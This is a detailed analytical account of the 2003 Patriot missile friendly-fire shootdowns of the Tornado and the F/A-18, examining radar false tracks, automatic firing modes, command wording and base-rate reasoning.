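A radar in good working order can still produce a false track. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, which was responsible for protecting US ground forces from air and missile attack, wrote a history of its part in the war after the invasion. The command found that the many electronic devices on the battlefield had created "cluttered cyberspace", in which signals interfered with one another and disrupted radars and communications. It thought this could have contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 and recommended a study of battlefield interference.

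Hawley is more definite, writing that Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist and attributing the false track to "radar electromagnetic interference". He does not say whether the interference came from other Patriot radars or another source.

According to Central Command's summary, as reported in a news story in the AI Incident Database, a battery instead mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and the command center then designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. The two versions may be compatible, because an echo from a real aircraft can put a false object on the screen.

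### Postol's hypothesis

A radar measures an object's distance by sending out a pulse, timing the echo and multiplying the delay by half the speed of light, since the pulse travels there and back. The calculation goes wrong if the echo comes from another radar's pulse. In 2004 Postol proposed that this had happened in Iraq when two similar Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft. A pulse from one radar would bounce off the aircraft and reach the other radar slightly late, and the computer would treat the echo as a more distant object.

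To derive the error, suppose an aircraft is at distance R from radar A and at distance R + ΔR from radar B. Radar A sends a pulse at time zero, and the echo returns at time 2R/c, where c is the speed of light. Radar B sends its own pulse a short time Δt later. That pulse travels R + ΔR to the aircraft and then R to radar A, so it arrives at time Δt + (2R + ΔR)/c. If radar A's computer treats it as an echo of radar A's own pulse, it multiplies that time by c/2 and gets a distance of

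R + (c·Δt + ΔR)/2

The aircraft's true distance is R, and the rest is the error. If the delay is 0.1 milliseconds and the aircraft is equally far from both radars (ΔR = 0), the false object appears about 15 km beyond the aircraft, half the distance light travels in that time. With the same delay, if the aircraft were 10 km farther from radar B than from radar A, the error would grow to about 20 km.

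The late echo arrives from the direction of the aircraft, so the false object lies on the same line of sight, but farther away and higher. An aircraft 30 km away at an altitude of 9 km would produce a false object 45 km away at an altitude of 13.5 km. Postol compares the effect to that of a repeater jammer, a device that sends radar pulses back late to create false targets.

### How a false object can move like a missile

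A false object produces a missile symbol only if it moves as a missile would for long enough that the computer classifies it as one. The object's motion depends partly on the aircraft's motion and partly on any change in the delay. The table gives two invented cases, each with a jet flying level at 9 km and 250 meters per second, about 0.85 times the speed of sound, and equally far from both radars.

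| Jet's motion over 25 seconds | Delay | Altitude of false object | Average speed of false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies away, from 4 km to about 10 km along the ground from the radar | Steady at 0.1 ms | Falls from 22.7 km to 18.9 km | 480 m/s |
| Approaches, from 40 km to about 34 km along the ground from the radar | Shrinks from 0.2 ms to 0.1 ms | Falls from 15.6 km to 12.9 km | 850 m/s |

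When the jet flies away, the radar's line of sight to it tilts down towards the horizon. The false object, at the far end of that line, drops and moves outward at nearly twice the jet's speed. When the jet approaches and the delay shrinks, the error falls from 30 km to 15 km, and the false object moves towards the radar at almost three times the speed of sound. According to Riggs, the Iraqi missiles that Patriot crews expected to face had about the same maximum speed.

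Postol's own example also uses a jet flying at 0.85 times the speed of sound and a delay of 0.1 milliseconds. Over 25 seconds, the false object's altitude, speed and descent rate resemble those of an Al Samoud or Al Fatah, two short-range Iraqi missiles. He notes that this happens only at certain aircraft altitudes and distances between the radars. Most late echoes would presumably not produce anything that looked like a missile.

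The hypothesis depends on the delay staying steady or changing smoothly. If it varied by 0.1 milliseconds from pulse to pulse, the false points would scatter over 15 km, and a computer would have trouble joining them into a track. Smooth change is plausible for two radars that send pulses at the same nominal rate. In the second case in the table, the delay changes by only 4 microseconds per second, as it would if the two radars' clocks ran at slightly different speeds. But the public record does not show whether Patriot's pulses are that regular, or how well the radar rejects pulses that are not its own.

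Under the formula, two batteries could show the same false track, but this would take more coincidences than a false track on one radar. For the same pair of pulses, the error has opposite signs at the two radars, so if radar A places a false object 15 km beyond the aircraft, radar B places one 15 km short of it. A third radar's pulse could arrive late at both, but the two false objects would coincide only if the delays and the lines of sight were similar.

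### The evidence for radar interference

The hypothesis requires two radars to have illuminated the same aircraft at once. Postol mapped the ranges at which Patriot batteries could illuminate aircraft at different altitudes, and marked an example of an area where the coverage of two radars overlapped and one could create false missiles for the other. He worked from estimated battery positions, using a slide from a 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command briefing, and assumed that the radars could search no lower than three degrees above the horizontal. With that limit, a radar can illuminate an aircraft at 30,000 feet from about 150 km away, so even widely spaced batteries can cover the same airspace.

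An overlap only makes interference possible, since a radar that can detect an aircraft may be doing something else at that moment. *Machine Failing* links false tracks of this kind to the loss of the F/A-18 but treats them as irrelevant to the Tornado.

The soldiers' experience in Kuwait is consistent with interference between radars. Commanders and soldiers told Riggs that they had never seen anything like the false missiles before Kuwait, where many batteries were fairly close together. His sources also said that the problem continued in training exercises at Fort Bliss in Texas after the war. If so, the cause was not specific to the desert or to Iraqi equipment.

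John Pike, the director of the research organization GlobalSecurity.org, thought there were several causes. He told Riggs that the system was "a haunted house" with many ghosts. In his view, every radar was reporting a separate track, and enough of them would confuse the computer. That could explain the extra symbols, but not, by itself, why one of them would follow a missile's path.

Postol put "An Informed Guess" in the title of his paper and invited corrections. *Machine Failing* later stated his mechanism as fact, although no published test confirms it. A fairly simple test would have been to switch off a neighboring radar and see whether the false track disappeared. This would have briefly left a gap in the defenses, and no published account describes anyone trying it.

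Neither the Army nor Raytheon appears to have responded publicly to the hypothesis. Earlier in 2004, a Raytheon spokesman had referred Riggs's questions to the Army, whose spokespeople said commanders could not discuss the shootdowns until the investigations ended. Pentagon, Army and Raytheon officials also declined on-camera interviews for CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*. In December 2004, the Army announced software improvements for better "identification, classification and correlation of airborne objects". Correlation means working out which tracks belong to the same object. The improvements may therefore have addressed false tracks, but the announcement did not mention them.

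### How an interceptor sent at a false track can hit an aircraft

Two interceptors reached Nathan White's jet, although an interceptor launched at a false track has no real target to hit. White's father told CBS News that, according to Navy officials, his son radioed the lead pilot that he could see the missiles, then turned, and the missiles turned to follow him. The officials thought it was over within about four seconds. If that account is right, the interceptors were steering towards the real aircraft by the end, even if the battery had fired at a false track.

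Postol's paper covers the false tracks but not the interceptors. Its geometry still suggests one way an interceptor fired at a false object could hit the aircraft that produced it. Both lie in the same direction from the radar, with the false object farther away, so an interceptor guided from the ground towards the false object would fly roughly towards the aircraft and reach it first. This explanation fits the PAC-2, which relies on guidance from the ground.

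Hawley assumes the missile was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the intended target. He writes that the seeker looked for a ballistic missile, did not find one and "found" the F/A-18, which he thinks was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time".

Hawley's explanation, as worded, relies heavily on chance, whereas in Postol's hypothesis the aircraft both creates the false target and lies in the interceptor's path to it. The two explanations can be combined. Ground guidance could have brought the interceptor close to the jet, and the seeker could have steered it the rest of the way. But if the false missile was still 15 km beyond the jet when the interceptor approached it, a PAC-3 might have flown past the jet before its seeker started searching. The distance between the false missile and the jet would have had to shrink by then, as it does when the delay falls. No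 public source gives that distance.

Hawley's account is the main evidence that the interceptors were PAC-3s, and Central Command's early statements do little to verify it. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that a military spokesperson said on 24 March 2003 that every Patriot fired so far had been a PAC-3. That would have included the missile that hit the Tornado, which later accounts identify as a PAC-2. In April, Central Command said that four PAC-3s had been fired, destroying only two Iraqi missiles, and that upgraded PAC-2s had made most of the other intercepts. It had not announced how many Patriots had been fired in total. The four PAC-3s were aimed at Iraqi missiles, so the figure neither confirms nor contradicts Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown.

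### Phantom targets in 1991

The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes how Patriot batteries fired at nonexistent missiles during the 1991 Gulf War. Patriots around Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, began engaging false targets on 18 January, two days before the first real missile attack in the Kuwait theater. The Pentagon's researchers counted 20 false detections by 23 January. One source said the batteries fired 22 interceptors at them, and an official said 24.

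An Army official said in September 1992 that the false tracks arose because stray signals entered the back of the radar and software flaws caused the computer to process them as targets. The signals came from American equipment, including surveillance aircraft, jamming pods on fighters, airport radars and communications systems. Technicians fitted makeshift shrouds to the backs of the radars and changed the software. Patriot units also switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire. During the first days, the computers had made this decision without the soldiers. The researchers found no Patriot engagement of a false target after 23 January.

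The soldiers had trouble recognizing these mistakes even afterwards. One battery received credit for the first successful Scud interception on 18 January, though no Scud had come. Another unit reported seeing the missile and hearing three powerful explosions, and a reconnaissance vehicle went out to look for chemical agent. The Pentagon's researchers found only one record from the time that correctly called the missile reports false. Interceptors explode whether or not they have a real target, so a launch at a false track can easily look like a success to people on the ground.

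The lack of a launch warning was a better clue, since it gave a battery some reason to doubt a missile on its screen. Satellites and other national surveillance systems had not reported a launch before the false engagements of 18 January. These systems did raise at least 60 false alarms during the war, most of them probably from misread heat sources such as exploding bombs.

The 1991 episode shows that friendly transmissions could produce false targets on a Patriot radar and that the Army knew this. It does not confirm Postol's hypothesis, because the stray signals in 1991 entered through the back of the radar, while his late echoes would enter through the front. *Machine Failing* argues that the interaction between neighboring radars was relatively unpredictable during development. That may be true of the exact mechanism, but the general risk was predictable after 1991.

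Hawley thinks the Army took the wrong lesson from the war. It was impressed with Patriot's automatic mode, despite the false targets and anecdotal reports of near-shootdowns of friendly aircraft. In 1992 he warned system and training developers at Fort Bliss about relying on automatic mode, but he "got nowhere".

The Army also had warnings from exercises that Patriot could fire on friendly aircraft. According to CBS News, a 1996 Pentagon report found "very high 'fratricide' levels" in Patriot tests of the early 1990s, and similar problems appeared in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a battery with simulated missiles would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s. Public descriptions of these exercises do not mention false tracks, so the exercises are stronger evidence of poor aircraft identification than of radar interference.

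### Reports from Jordan and Kuwait in early 2003

False missiles appeared on a Patriot battery's screens in Jordan before the invasion. Riggs learned this from an internal Army presentation that had briefly appeared on Fort Bliss's public website by mistake. According to the presentation, nobody had passed the information to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and sharing it could have reduced the problem. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (September 2003), an information paper, states more broadly that information on anomalies at Patriot sites did not flow between Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan.

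Riggs saw the problem himself in February 2003, soon after he joined the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, at Camp Virginia in Kuwait. Soldiers in the battalion's operations center were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when a Raytheon employee threw open the door and shouted, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs they had almost shot down a Navy F/A-18. Riggs does not explain how the employee knew.

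This battalion, whose fire later killed White, had nearly made a similar mistake with the same type of aircraft weeks before the war. It is unclear whether the symbol in February came from a false track or from the jet's own track with the wrong classification. Riggs reports that both happened in Kuwait and that false tracks that matched no real object were more common. Postol's hypothesis would blur the distinction, because the jet would be the source of the false track.

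Riggs watched a battalion officer write daily reports on the false tracks, and the officer said these reports were going to higher command. After repeated incidents, the battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Joe Fischetti, confronted Raytheon's representative and demanded, "Tell me what's wrong!" Raytheon's trainer on site could not reproduce the false tracks for training. The false tracks also made real missiles harder to believe. A soldier in the control station during the war's first interception, on 20 March, told Riggs's team that he had at first wondered whether the missile was real.

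Military.com's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms*, a summary of Riggs's later reporting, reports hundreds of false tracks before and during the invasion. It also quotes a log entry from about 12 hours before the Tornado was lost, in which a battery "auto engaged a spurious track". The missile launched before the crew could override the system. Space Command, which operated the warning satellites, confirmed that the track was spurious. If the log is accurate, the official count of eleven engagements omits at least this launch. The launch was also the clearest warning before the Tornado was lost, because it showed that the system could fire at a false track in combat before the crew could stop it.

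CBS News reports that Patriot's computers usually corrected false missile tracks on their own. The RAF Board similarly thought that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, although the Tornado's track was real. Many false missiles might therefore have disappeared after a short delay without anyone understanding their cause. The published accounts do not show how long the corrections took.

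### Why the record changed neither settings nor rules

Riggs saw no change in the rules of engagement in response to the false tracks. He describes the batteries as "weapons free", which he says meant a battalion could launch without higher approval. According to The Cove's article, the battery that shot down the Tornado was under the stricter "weapons tight", so the orders may have differed between units or classes of target. None of the published accounts mentions a special rule for suspected false missiles.

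Part of the reason was that the evidence was scattered. A battalion in Kuwait could think it had a local fault while units in Jordan and Saudi Arabia were also seeing anomalies. At least one battalion sent daily reports up the chain of command, but no public source records who read them or what they decided.

The people who might have acted also did not know what was causing the false tracks. In 1991 technicians could put a shroud on the back of the radar because they had some idea where the signals were getting in. If Postol is right, the false echoes of 2003 came off the aircraft that the radar was supposed to see, so any shroud that blocked them would also have blinded the radar. Separating the batteries or coordinating their radars might have helped, but according to the U.S. Army's information paper, units were working out how to combine their defenses with other Patriot battalions "on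 the fly". The same paper described as "minimal" the general knowledge of Patriot's initialization data, the tables that crews load to set up the system, and of how those data affect an air battle. Few soldiers in the field could therefore have changed the settings with confidence.

Maintenance probably took up much of the available experts' time, and a false track that vanished by itself was presumably less urgent than a radar that did not work. According to the Arms Control Association, desert conditions caused Patriot radars to malfunction regularly until two days before the invasion, and Raytheon sent engineers to get them working.

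Commanders could have changed how batteries fired without knowing the cause of the false tracks, as they had in 1991 when they switched to manual mode, but they had serious reasons to hesitate. Intelligence officers had told the battalion to expect a preemptive strike, possibly with chemical warheads. The 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command later estimated that crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7, a short-range rocket in Iraq's arsenal. Although Hawley criticizes automatic mode, he also thinks ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for as much human control as semi-automatic mode requires.

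Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation into Patriot's performance in 1991, told CBS News that the batteries should have "stood down" once their crews knew of the problem. That would have saved White, but it would also have left troops exposed to the real missiles that Patriot intercepted. The Army could instead have kept the batteries in action and ordered crews to wait a few seconds, or to check for a satellite launch report where time allowed. It could have justified such an order by the experience of 1991 and, from 22 March, by that day's launch at a false track.

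According to Hawley, after the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently so that someone would take a second look before a launch. But the batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

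## How two batteries and their command center mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile

The loss of the Tornado made coalition pilots wary of Patriot. On Monday, 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, in Iraq. The pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery* reported these details the next day, citing US Central Command. CBS News and UPI date the incident to 25 March, but UPI also dates the Tornado's loss a day late, so the 24th is more likely.

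The pilot's mistake may have followed an error by the Patriot system. According to Government Executive, the crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and the radar had misidentified the F-16 as a foe. UPI, citing a newspaper report, adds that the soldiers were sheltering from artillery. A radar lock does not prove that a launch was imminent, but the pilot had little reason to wait.

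Other pilots had similar encounters. Trench Art quotes an F-16 pilot who complained that Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis". Some pilots had dropped chaff, strips of material that confuse a radar, and called controllers in AWACS aircraft to get a battery to break its lock. Nathan White, the Navy pilot who died on 2 April, had written home about steering clear of the Patriots.

CBS News says the reporter Robert Riggs was working at the damaged battery. He had traveled into Iraq with Echo Battery, which fired at White nine days later. The damaged battery may therefore have been Echo Battery, although neither CBS News nor Riggs says so.

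### The standby measure

Within days of the Tornado's loss, commanders changed how the batteries fired. According to UPI, British Group Captain Simon Dobb announced that the Americans had re-evaluated their rules of engagement, and he assured his crews there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement".

According to *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons, after the change batteries kept their launchers on standby and used manual (semi-automatic) mode for anti-radiation missiles. Firing at a suspected anti-radiation missile now took two human actions, one to make the launchers ready and another to authorize the shot. The batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the only human action needed to fire at one was making the launchers ready.

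The new measures were looser for ballistic missiles because these leave so little time to react. *Army of None* adds that nothing had yet suggested that Patriot might confuse an aircraft with a ballistic missile. But Riggs reported that Echo's parent battalion had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18 in February, when the screen showed a ballistic missile symbol. The new measures gave less protection against this mistake, which soldiers in the battalion already knew about, than against the one that had just killed two airmen.

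### From the first report to the launch

Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the USS Kitty Hawk. White was flying as wingman to his squadron commander and wearing night-vision goggles. Below them, Patriot batteries were defending the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it drove north about 50 miles from Baghdad, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The area included the Karbala Gap, a chokepoint on the invasion route. Riggs reports that intelligence officers had told the battalion before the war to expect heavy attacks there by missiles with chemical warheads, and that the crews were on high alert.

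According to Central Command's summary, as reported by The Washington Post, a battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command center, which then designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the jet and also decided that it was a missile, heading for the battery and the unit it was defending.

Riggs identifies the battery that fired as Echo and relies on unnamed Army sources for what the soldiers saw. Echo's screen showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and it did not resemble any false track the crew had seen before. The command center's screen also showed the missile, along with a second target that the radar had classified as unknown. Seconds before the predicted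 impact, an officer at the center ordered Echo to ready its launchers, and two missiles launched automatically.

White saw two white flashes through his goggles, radioed that he could see two launches, and tried to evade them. UPI reports that he died six seconds later, while NBC News gives less than ten. On the ground, the display, which had wrongly shown a ballistic missile, now wrongly showed that the missile was gone, and the crews were euphoric. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

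White's turn was itself a sign that the target was not a ballistic missile, because ballistic missiles do not dodge. White's widow, Akiko, later sued Raytheon over the shootdown, and the company raised the turn in court. *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (Stearns, 2008) lists Raytheon's arguments, several of which cite an August 2003 letter from the commander of US naval forces in the region. One was that the soldiers failed to recognize the evasive action and send a hold-fire order, which makes interceptors destroy themselves and works until impact. But the soldiers would have had only six to ten seconds to notice the turn, understand it and send the order. The missile symbol would also have shown the turn only if it was following the jet.

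### Why "ready" meant "fire"

Three accounts describe the order to take the launchers off standby, each in different words. Hawley quotes the battalion's tactical director as saying, "Bring your launchers to ready." Riggs writes that the officer wanted the launchers brought "up to operate", and Central Command wrote that the center ordered the battery "to launch status".

Hawley says that the tactical director wanted only to prepare for an engagement. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot under pressure. The track already met the computer's criteria for firing, so only the launchers' standby status prevented a launch. When the first launcher became ready, it fired.

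If the screen had displayed an anti-radiation missile, the same order would have done what the tactical director intended, because manual mode would have required a separate authorization. The effect of "ready" therefore depended on how the computer classified the target. The standby measure had turned a command about the state of the equipment into the last human decision before a launch, but the wording of the command had not changed.

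This also defeated the purpose of the measure, because in automatic mode the second look commanders wanted had to come before the order to make the launchers ready. An officer who thought the order was only preparation would naturally give it first to save time, and expect to look at the track while the launchers were getting ready.

Hawley's explanation is hard to reconcile with parts of Central Command's summary. According to NBC News, the summary said the center's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which sounds like a decision to fire. The Washington Post also reports that the center ordered the launch of two missiles. But in the passage NBC News quotes, the center orders only "launch status". The tactical director may have expected to fire within seconds and still have thought the final decision had yet to be made. The summary added that soldiers had violated procedures for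 obtaining launch status, but did not specify which procedures.

### How much the agreement was worth

Before the Patriot launch, operators at two batteries and the command center all believed the missile was real. Central Command wrote that the matching reports had made them "increasingly confident" that they were all detecting the same hostile missile and that the detection was accurate. A second battery's report justifies more confidence only to the extent that the battery could have been right when the first was wrong.

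An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Of 1,000 suspicious tracks, 100 are missiles. A battery displays a missile symbol for 90 percent of the missiles and, by mistake, for 10 percent of the other 900 tracks. It therefore displays 90 correct missile symbols and 90 wrong ones, so a track it reports as a missile has a 50 percent chance of being one. The table gives the chance after a second battery has also reported a missile.

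| How the second report comes about (all figures illustrative) | Missiles that both report | Errors that both report | Chance of a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second battery makes its errors independently | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| A shared cause makes it repeat 80 percent of the first battery's errors | 81 | 72 | 53% |
| It displays the first battery's conclusion, received over a data link | 90 | 90 | 50% |

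In all three cases the soldiers would see two batteries reporting one missile. If the errors had a shared cause but the soldiers assumed the batteries were independent, they would put their chance of being right at 90 percent when it was actually little better than 50 percent.

The command center has no radar, so its agreement added no independent evidence. The two batteries were the only possible sources of evidence, and it is not publicly known how independent they were of each other. The Washington Post reports that the second battery, Echo, detected the jet, which suggests that Echo's radar made its own measurements. But the first battery had already reported a missile, and the center had already designated the track as one. If that designation reached Echo's screen before Echo's own computer had classified the object, Echo's crew may have mistaken a repeat of the first report for confirmation.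 UPI notes that Patriot also uses data from other units to determine whether a track is friendly, so the batteries were not designed to reach that conclusion separately.

Both batteries might have been wrong even if they measured the aircraft separately. If they ran the same classification software with the same limits, they would probably misclassify the same flight path. According to Stearns, the Army concluded that an "electromagnetic anomaly" had affected the performance of the battery involved. Interference can affect more than one radar.

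If two radars in different places independently measured an object at the same position, the batteries had good evidence that something was there, because a false track would seldom line up from both directions. But they would have had little new evidence that it was a missile. A matching position would fit Central Command's version, in which both batteries misclassified White's real jet. It would fit less well with the view of Hawley and *Army of None* that the missile was a false track, unless one battery's data had created the match.

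The predicted impact point probably made the supposed missile more convincing, though it was not separate evidence either. Once its engine has stopped, a ballistic missile moves under gravity and air resistance, so a computer can calculate its launch and landing points from its position and velocity. The same calculation will produce a landing point for an aircraft if the computer wrongly assumes that the aircraft is coasting. Ignoring air resistance, an object at an altitude of 9 km moving horizontally at 250 meters per second would hit the ground about 43 seconds later and 11 km farther on. A battery at that point would appear to be the target of any jet flying towards it at that height and speed.

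But the jet does not fall, so the predicted impact point keeps moving ahead of it. In this example it would shift by 2.5 km in ten seconds, whereas a real missile's would stay roughly where it was. Neither Riggs nor Central Command's summary, as reported, mentions whether the predicted point on Echo's position moved. The prediction made the situation look urgent, which discouraged the crew from watching long enough to find out.

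The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had also looked for agreement from other units. According to *Army of None*, the lieutenant in charge radioed them to ask whether they saw an anti-radiation missile, and none did. The book argues that this meant little because the other radars may not have been in a position to see it. That is fair if they were facing elsewhere, but a second battery that is watching the same airspace and reports no missile should lower confidence as much as a matching report raises it. In the example above, if the second battery makes its errors independently, the lack of a matching report cuts the chance of a missile from 50 percent to 10 percent. The crew would have needed to know which way the other radars were pointing to use this evidence.

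### The speed data that nobody read in time

The clearest sign that the target was not a missile was its speed, which was one tab away on the "track amplification data" page. Riggs reports that the interceptors were leaving the launchers before anyone could check it.

Riggs's team had left Echo before the shootdown, so his account of that night comes from the unnamed sources. The battalion's data recorders were reportedly not working. Riggs's information about other units is not always reliable. He reports in one place that the Tornado appeared on radar as a ballistic missile and in another that it appeared as a cruise missile, while the British inquiry found that Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile.

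The Navy commander's letter supports Riggs on the speed data. Raytheon cited it for the claim that the tactical director had apparently failed to "amplify" the data before firing, in violation of special instructions from the coalition's air commander. Raytheon had an interest in blaming the soldiers, and no court tested the claim, because Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the case in December 2008 to protect state secrets, including Patriot's classification software and the battery's rules of engagement. But the letter came from the Navy, more than five months before Riggs published his story, so the commander was probably not just repeating him.

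If Raytheon described the instructions correctly, soldiers were already under orders on 2 April to check the data before a launch. But in automatic mode, Patriot would fire whether or not anyone had opened the page showing the data, and the misunderstanding about "ready" left the tactical director no time to open it.

Whether the page would have exposed the mistake depends on what the symbol represented. If it was the jet's own track, as in Central Command's version, the page should have shown an aircraft's speed, well below that of the Iraqi missiles the crews were expecting. A false track could have moved at a missile's speed, and the page might have made the crew even more confident. *Army of None* describes the track as false, and states that White's own aircraft was answering IFF queries and appeared on the radar as an aircraft. Raytheon argued that White might not have switched his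 transponder on. The Navy letter, like other reports, stated that an AWACS aircraft was correctly tracking him as friendly.

The unknown target on the command center's screen may have been another cue. Riggs does not say where it was, but it could have been the other F/A-18. If it was, and the missile symbol was White's own track, the supposed missile was flying alongside an aircraft. A ballistic missile would not keep pace with an aircraft, though it might cross its path. To notice this, the operators would have had to compare the two tracks for several seconds while the supposed missile appeared to be about to hit Echo.

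UPI gives a fuller list of the checks operators were supposed to make on an unidentified target: sending an IFF query, calling up the battalion's data on the target and displaying the history of its flight path. The history could have been as useful as the speed, since a returning jet has usually been in the air far longer than a short-range missile could be. But it would have helped only if Patriot had followed the jet for long enough and kept its earlier path under the same track.

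### Alpha Battery and the second F/A-18

After White's death, Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 suddenly change from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. Alpha had orders to launch, according to Riggs's sources, but its officers waited to examine the flight data more closely, and the jet returned safely to the carrier.

Alpha had more time because it was farther back. A missile traveling at three times the speed of sound would need about three minutes to cover 100 miles, while Echo's crew believed they had only seconds. If the jet had already flown some way south, Alpha would have had less time. The sudden change of symbol was also suspicious, since a ballistic missile would not normally look like an aircraft during the first part of its flight.

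Riggs does not report what the officers found in the data, so it is not certain that they recognized the jet by its speed. They may simply have waited until the computer changed the symbol again or the jet had flown on. They had also been told to fire, but confirmation from above did not convince them as it had convinced Echo, and the reason is not recorded.

### Echo and the fifteen missiles

The next day Echo's radar displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command center and was therefore allowed to fire, but its officers did not trust the system enough to do so. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. Hawley writes that after the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire, even in self-defense. If Riggs is right about Echo's authority, that order had not yet reached the battery or did not yet apply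 to it.

Patriot batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in the whole war, so the number alone was a reason to doubt that fifteen were attacking one battery. The crew had no such reason to doubt the single missile displayed the night before, which had a plausible launch point and impact point. By the next day they may also have learned what they had hit, though Riggs reports only that their euphoria was short-lived.

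The lost connection may even have helped on 3 April, because no command center was telling Echo that the missiles were real. The officers had only their own radar to judge by, and they had seen it produce false missiles for weeks. In the earlier shootdown, isolation did harm: the Tornado's crew died partly because the battery below them was cut off from the wider air picture.

Riggs does not say whether Echo's launchers were on standby that day. If they were, the crew could also prevent a launch by doing nothing, whereas with ready launchers in automatic mode they would have had to stop the system before it fired at the first of the fifteen tracks. In that case the standby measure worked as commanders intended, because nobody gave the order to make the launchers ready. If the tracks had been real missiles, the same caution could have led to the deaths of Echo's crew and the troops around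 them.

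## The gap between Patriot's design conditions and the war in Iraq

The automatic mode in which Patriot fired on Nathan White's jet came from a system for nuclear war, according to Hawley. When he asked a systems engineer at Patriot's prime contractor where the mode's engagement logic came from, the engineer said it was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. This remark, which Hawley reported in 2017, is the only public evidence for the link. But Hawley had worked on Patriot's development before the Army fielded it, so he was well placed to judge whether the answer made sense.

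### From Safeguard to Patriot

Safeguard was meant to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once its crew gave the go-ahead, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was a reasonable choice for a nuclear war, in which people would tolerate very high risks. No friendly aircraft fly so high up, and wasting an interceptor would matter far less than letting a warhead through.

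Patriot engages targets at much lower altitudes, where both sides' aircraft fly and radar returns are harder to interpret. Hawley considers classification mistakes far more likely there than they were for Safeguard, and he thinks the Army never fully understood the difference.

Hawley took part in a series of studies that gave the Army early advice on the subject, between the late 1970s and January 1984, when the first Patriot units received the system. Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of operating, but the studies supported the view that the engagement logic was too brittle for use against aircraft. The first guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. It stayed in the system because it was already available and because a mostly automated defense might be useful in some Cold War situations.

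That guidance dated from a time when Patriot was an antiaircraft weapon, so it did not settle what to do in Iraq. From 1988, upgrades allowed Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and even Hawley thinks semi-automatic mode is too slow for those. The Army therefore had a good reason to use automatic mode against missiles. But the original objection still applied to any aircraft that the computer mistook for a missile, because the wrong symbol put a target that needed human judgment among those that needed a fast response.

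Hawley writes in his 2007 review that developers and users "edged into" the situation of 2003 as engineers added more automation to deal with new threats. No single decision may ever have required someone to compare the conditions Safeguard was built for with those Patriot would face.

### Heavy attacks and heavy traffic

The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software "seemed to be a poor match" for the war in Iraq. The system operated largely automatically, and instructors had taught crews to trust the software. The Board thought both were necessary for "heavy missile attacks". In such an attack, several missiles may arrive together, and operators cannot examine each one. Most missile symbols are also correct in these conditions, so trusting them does little harm.

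Over 30 days in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board describes this as a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy objects, though these figures give about 4,600 to 1. That averages almost 1,400 sorties a day and one missile engagement about every three days.

The ratio would be even higher if it accounted for how long each object was in the air. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for an MIT course, gives the flight time of an Iraqi Al Samoud missile as three to four minutes. If each coalition sortie spent half an hour in view of a Patriot radar, friendly aircraft would have been in view for about 1.2 million minutes in total, and nine missiles for at most 36 minutes. At a random moment, an object on a Patriot screen would then have been over 30,000 times as likely to be a friendly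 aircraft as a missile that needed intercepting.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a 2022 commentary by the journalist Kelsey Atherton, argues that the Army sent Patriot to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks and that this assumption "no longer applied" once the coalition controlled the air. Commanders had reason to expect missiles, possibly with chemical warheads, but they could also estimate the number of friendly flights because the coalition was planning them. Even if Iraq had fired ten times as many missiles at defended areas, the coalition would have flown about 450 sorties for each one. Commanders could therefore have worked out before the war that friendly aircraft would greatly outnumber missiles.

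### How much a missile symbol could mean

There were two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. The Defense Science Board points out that many batteries could see the same aircraft, so there were potentially millions of chances for a mistake. If each of 60 fire units had observed every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations and one wrong engagement for every 1.2 million. The system was extremely reliable by that measure. But real targets were so rare that even a tiny error rate could produce as many mistakes as there were targets, and two of the eleven official engagements were wrong.

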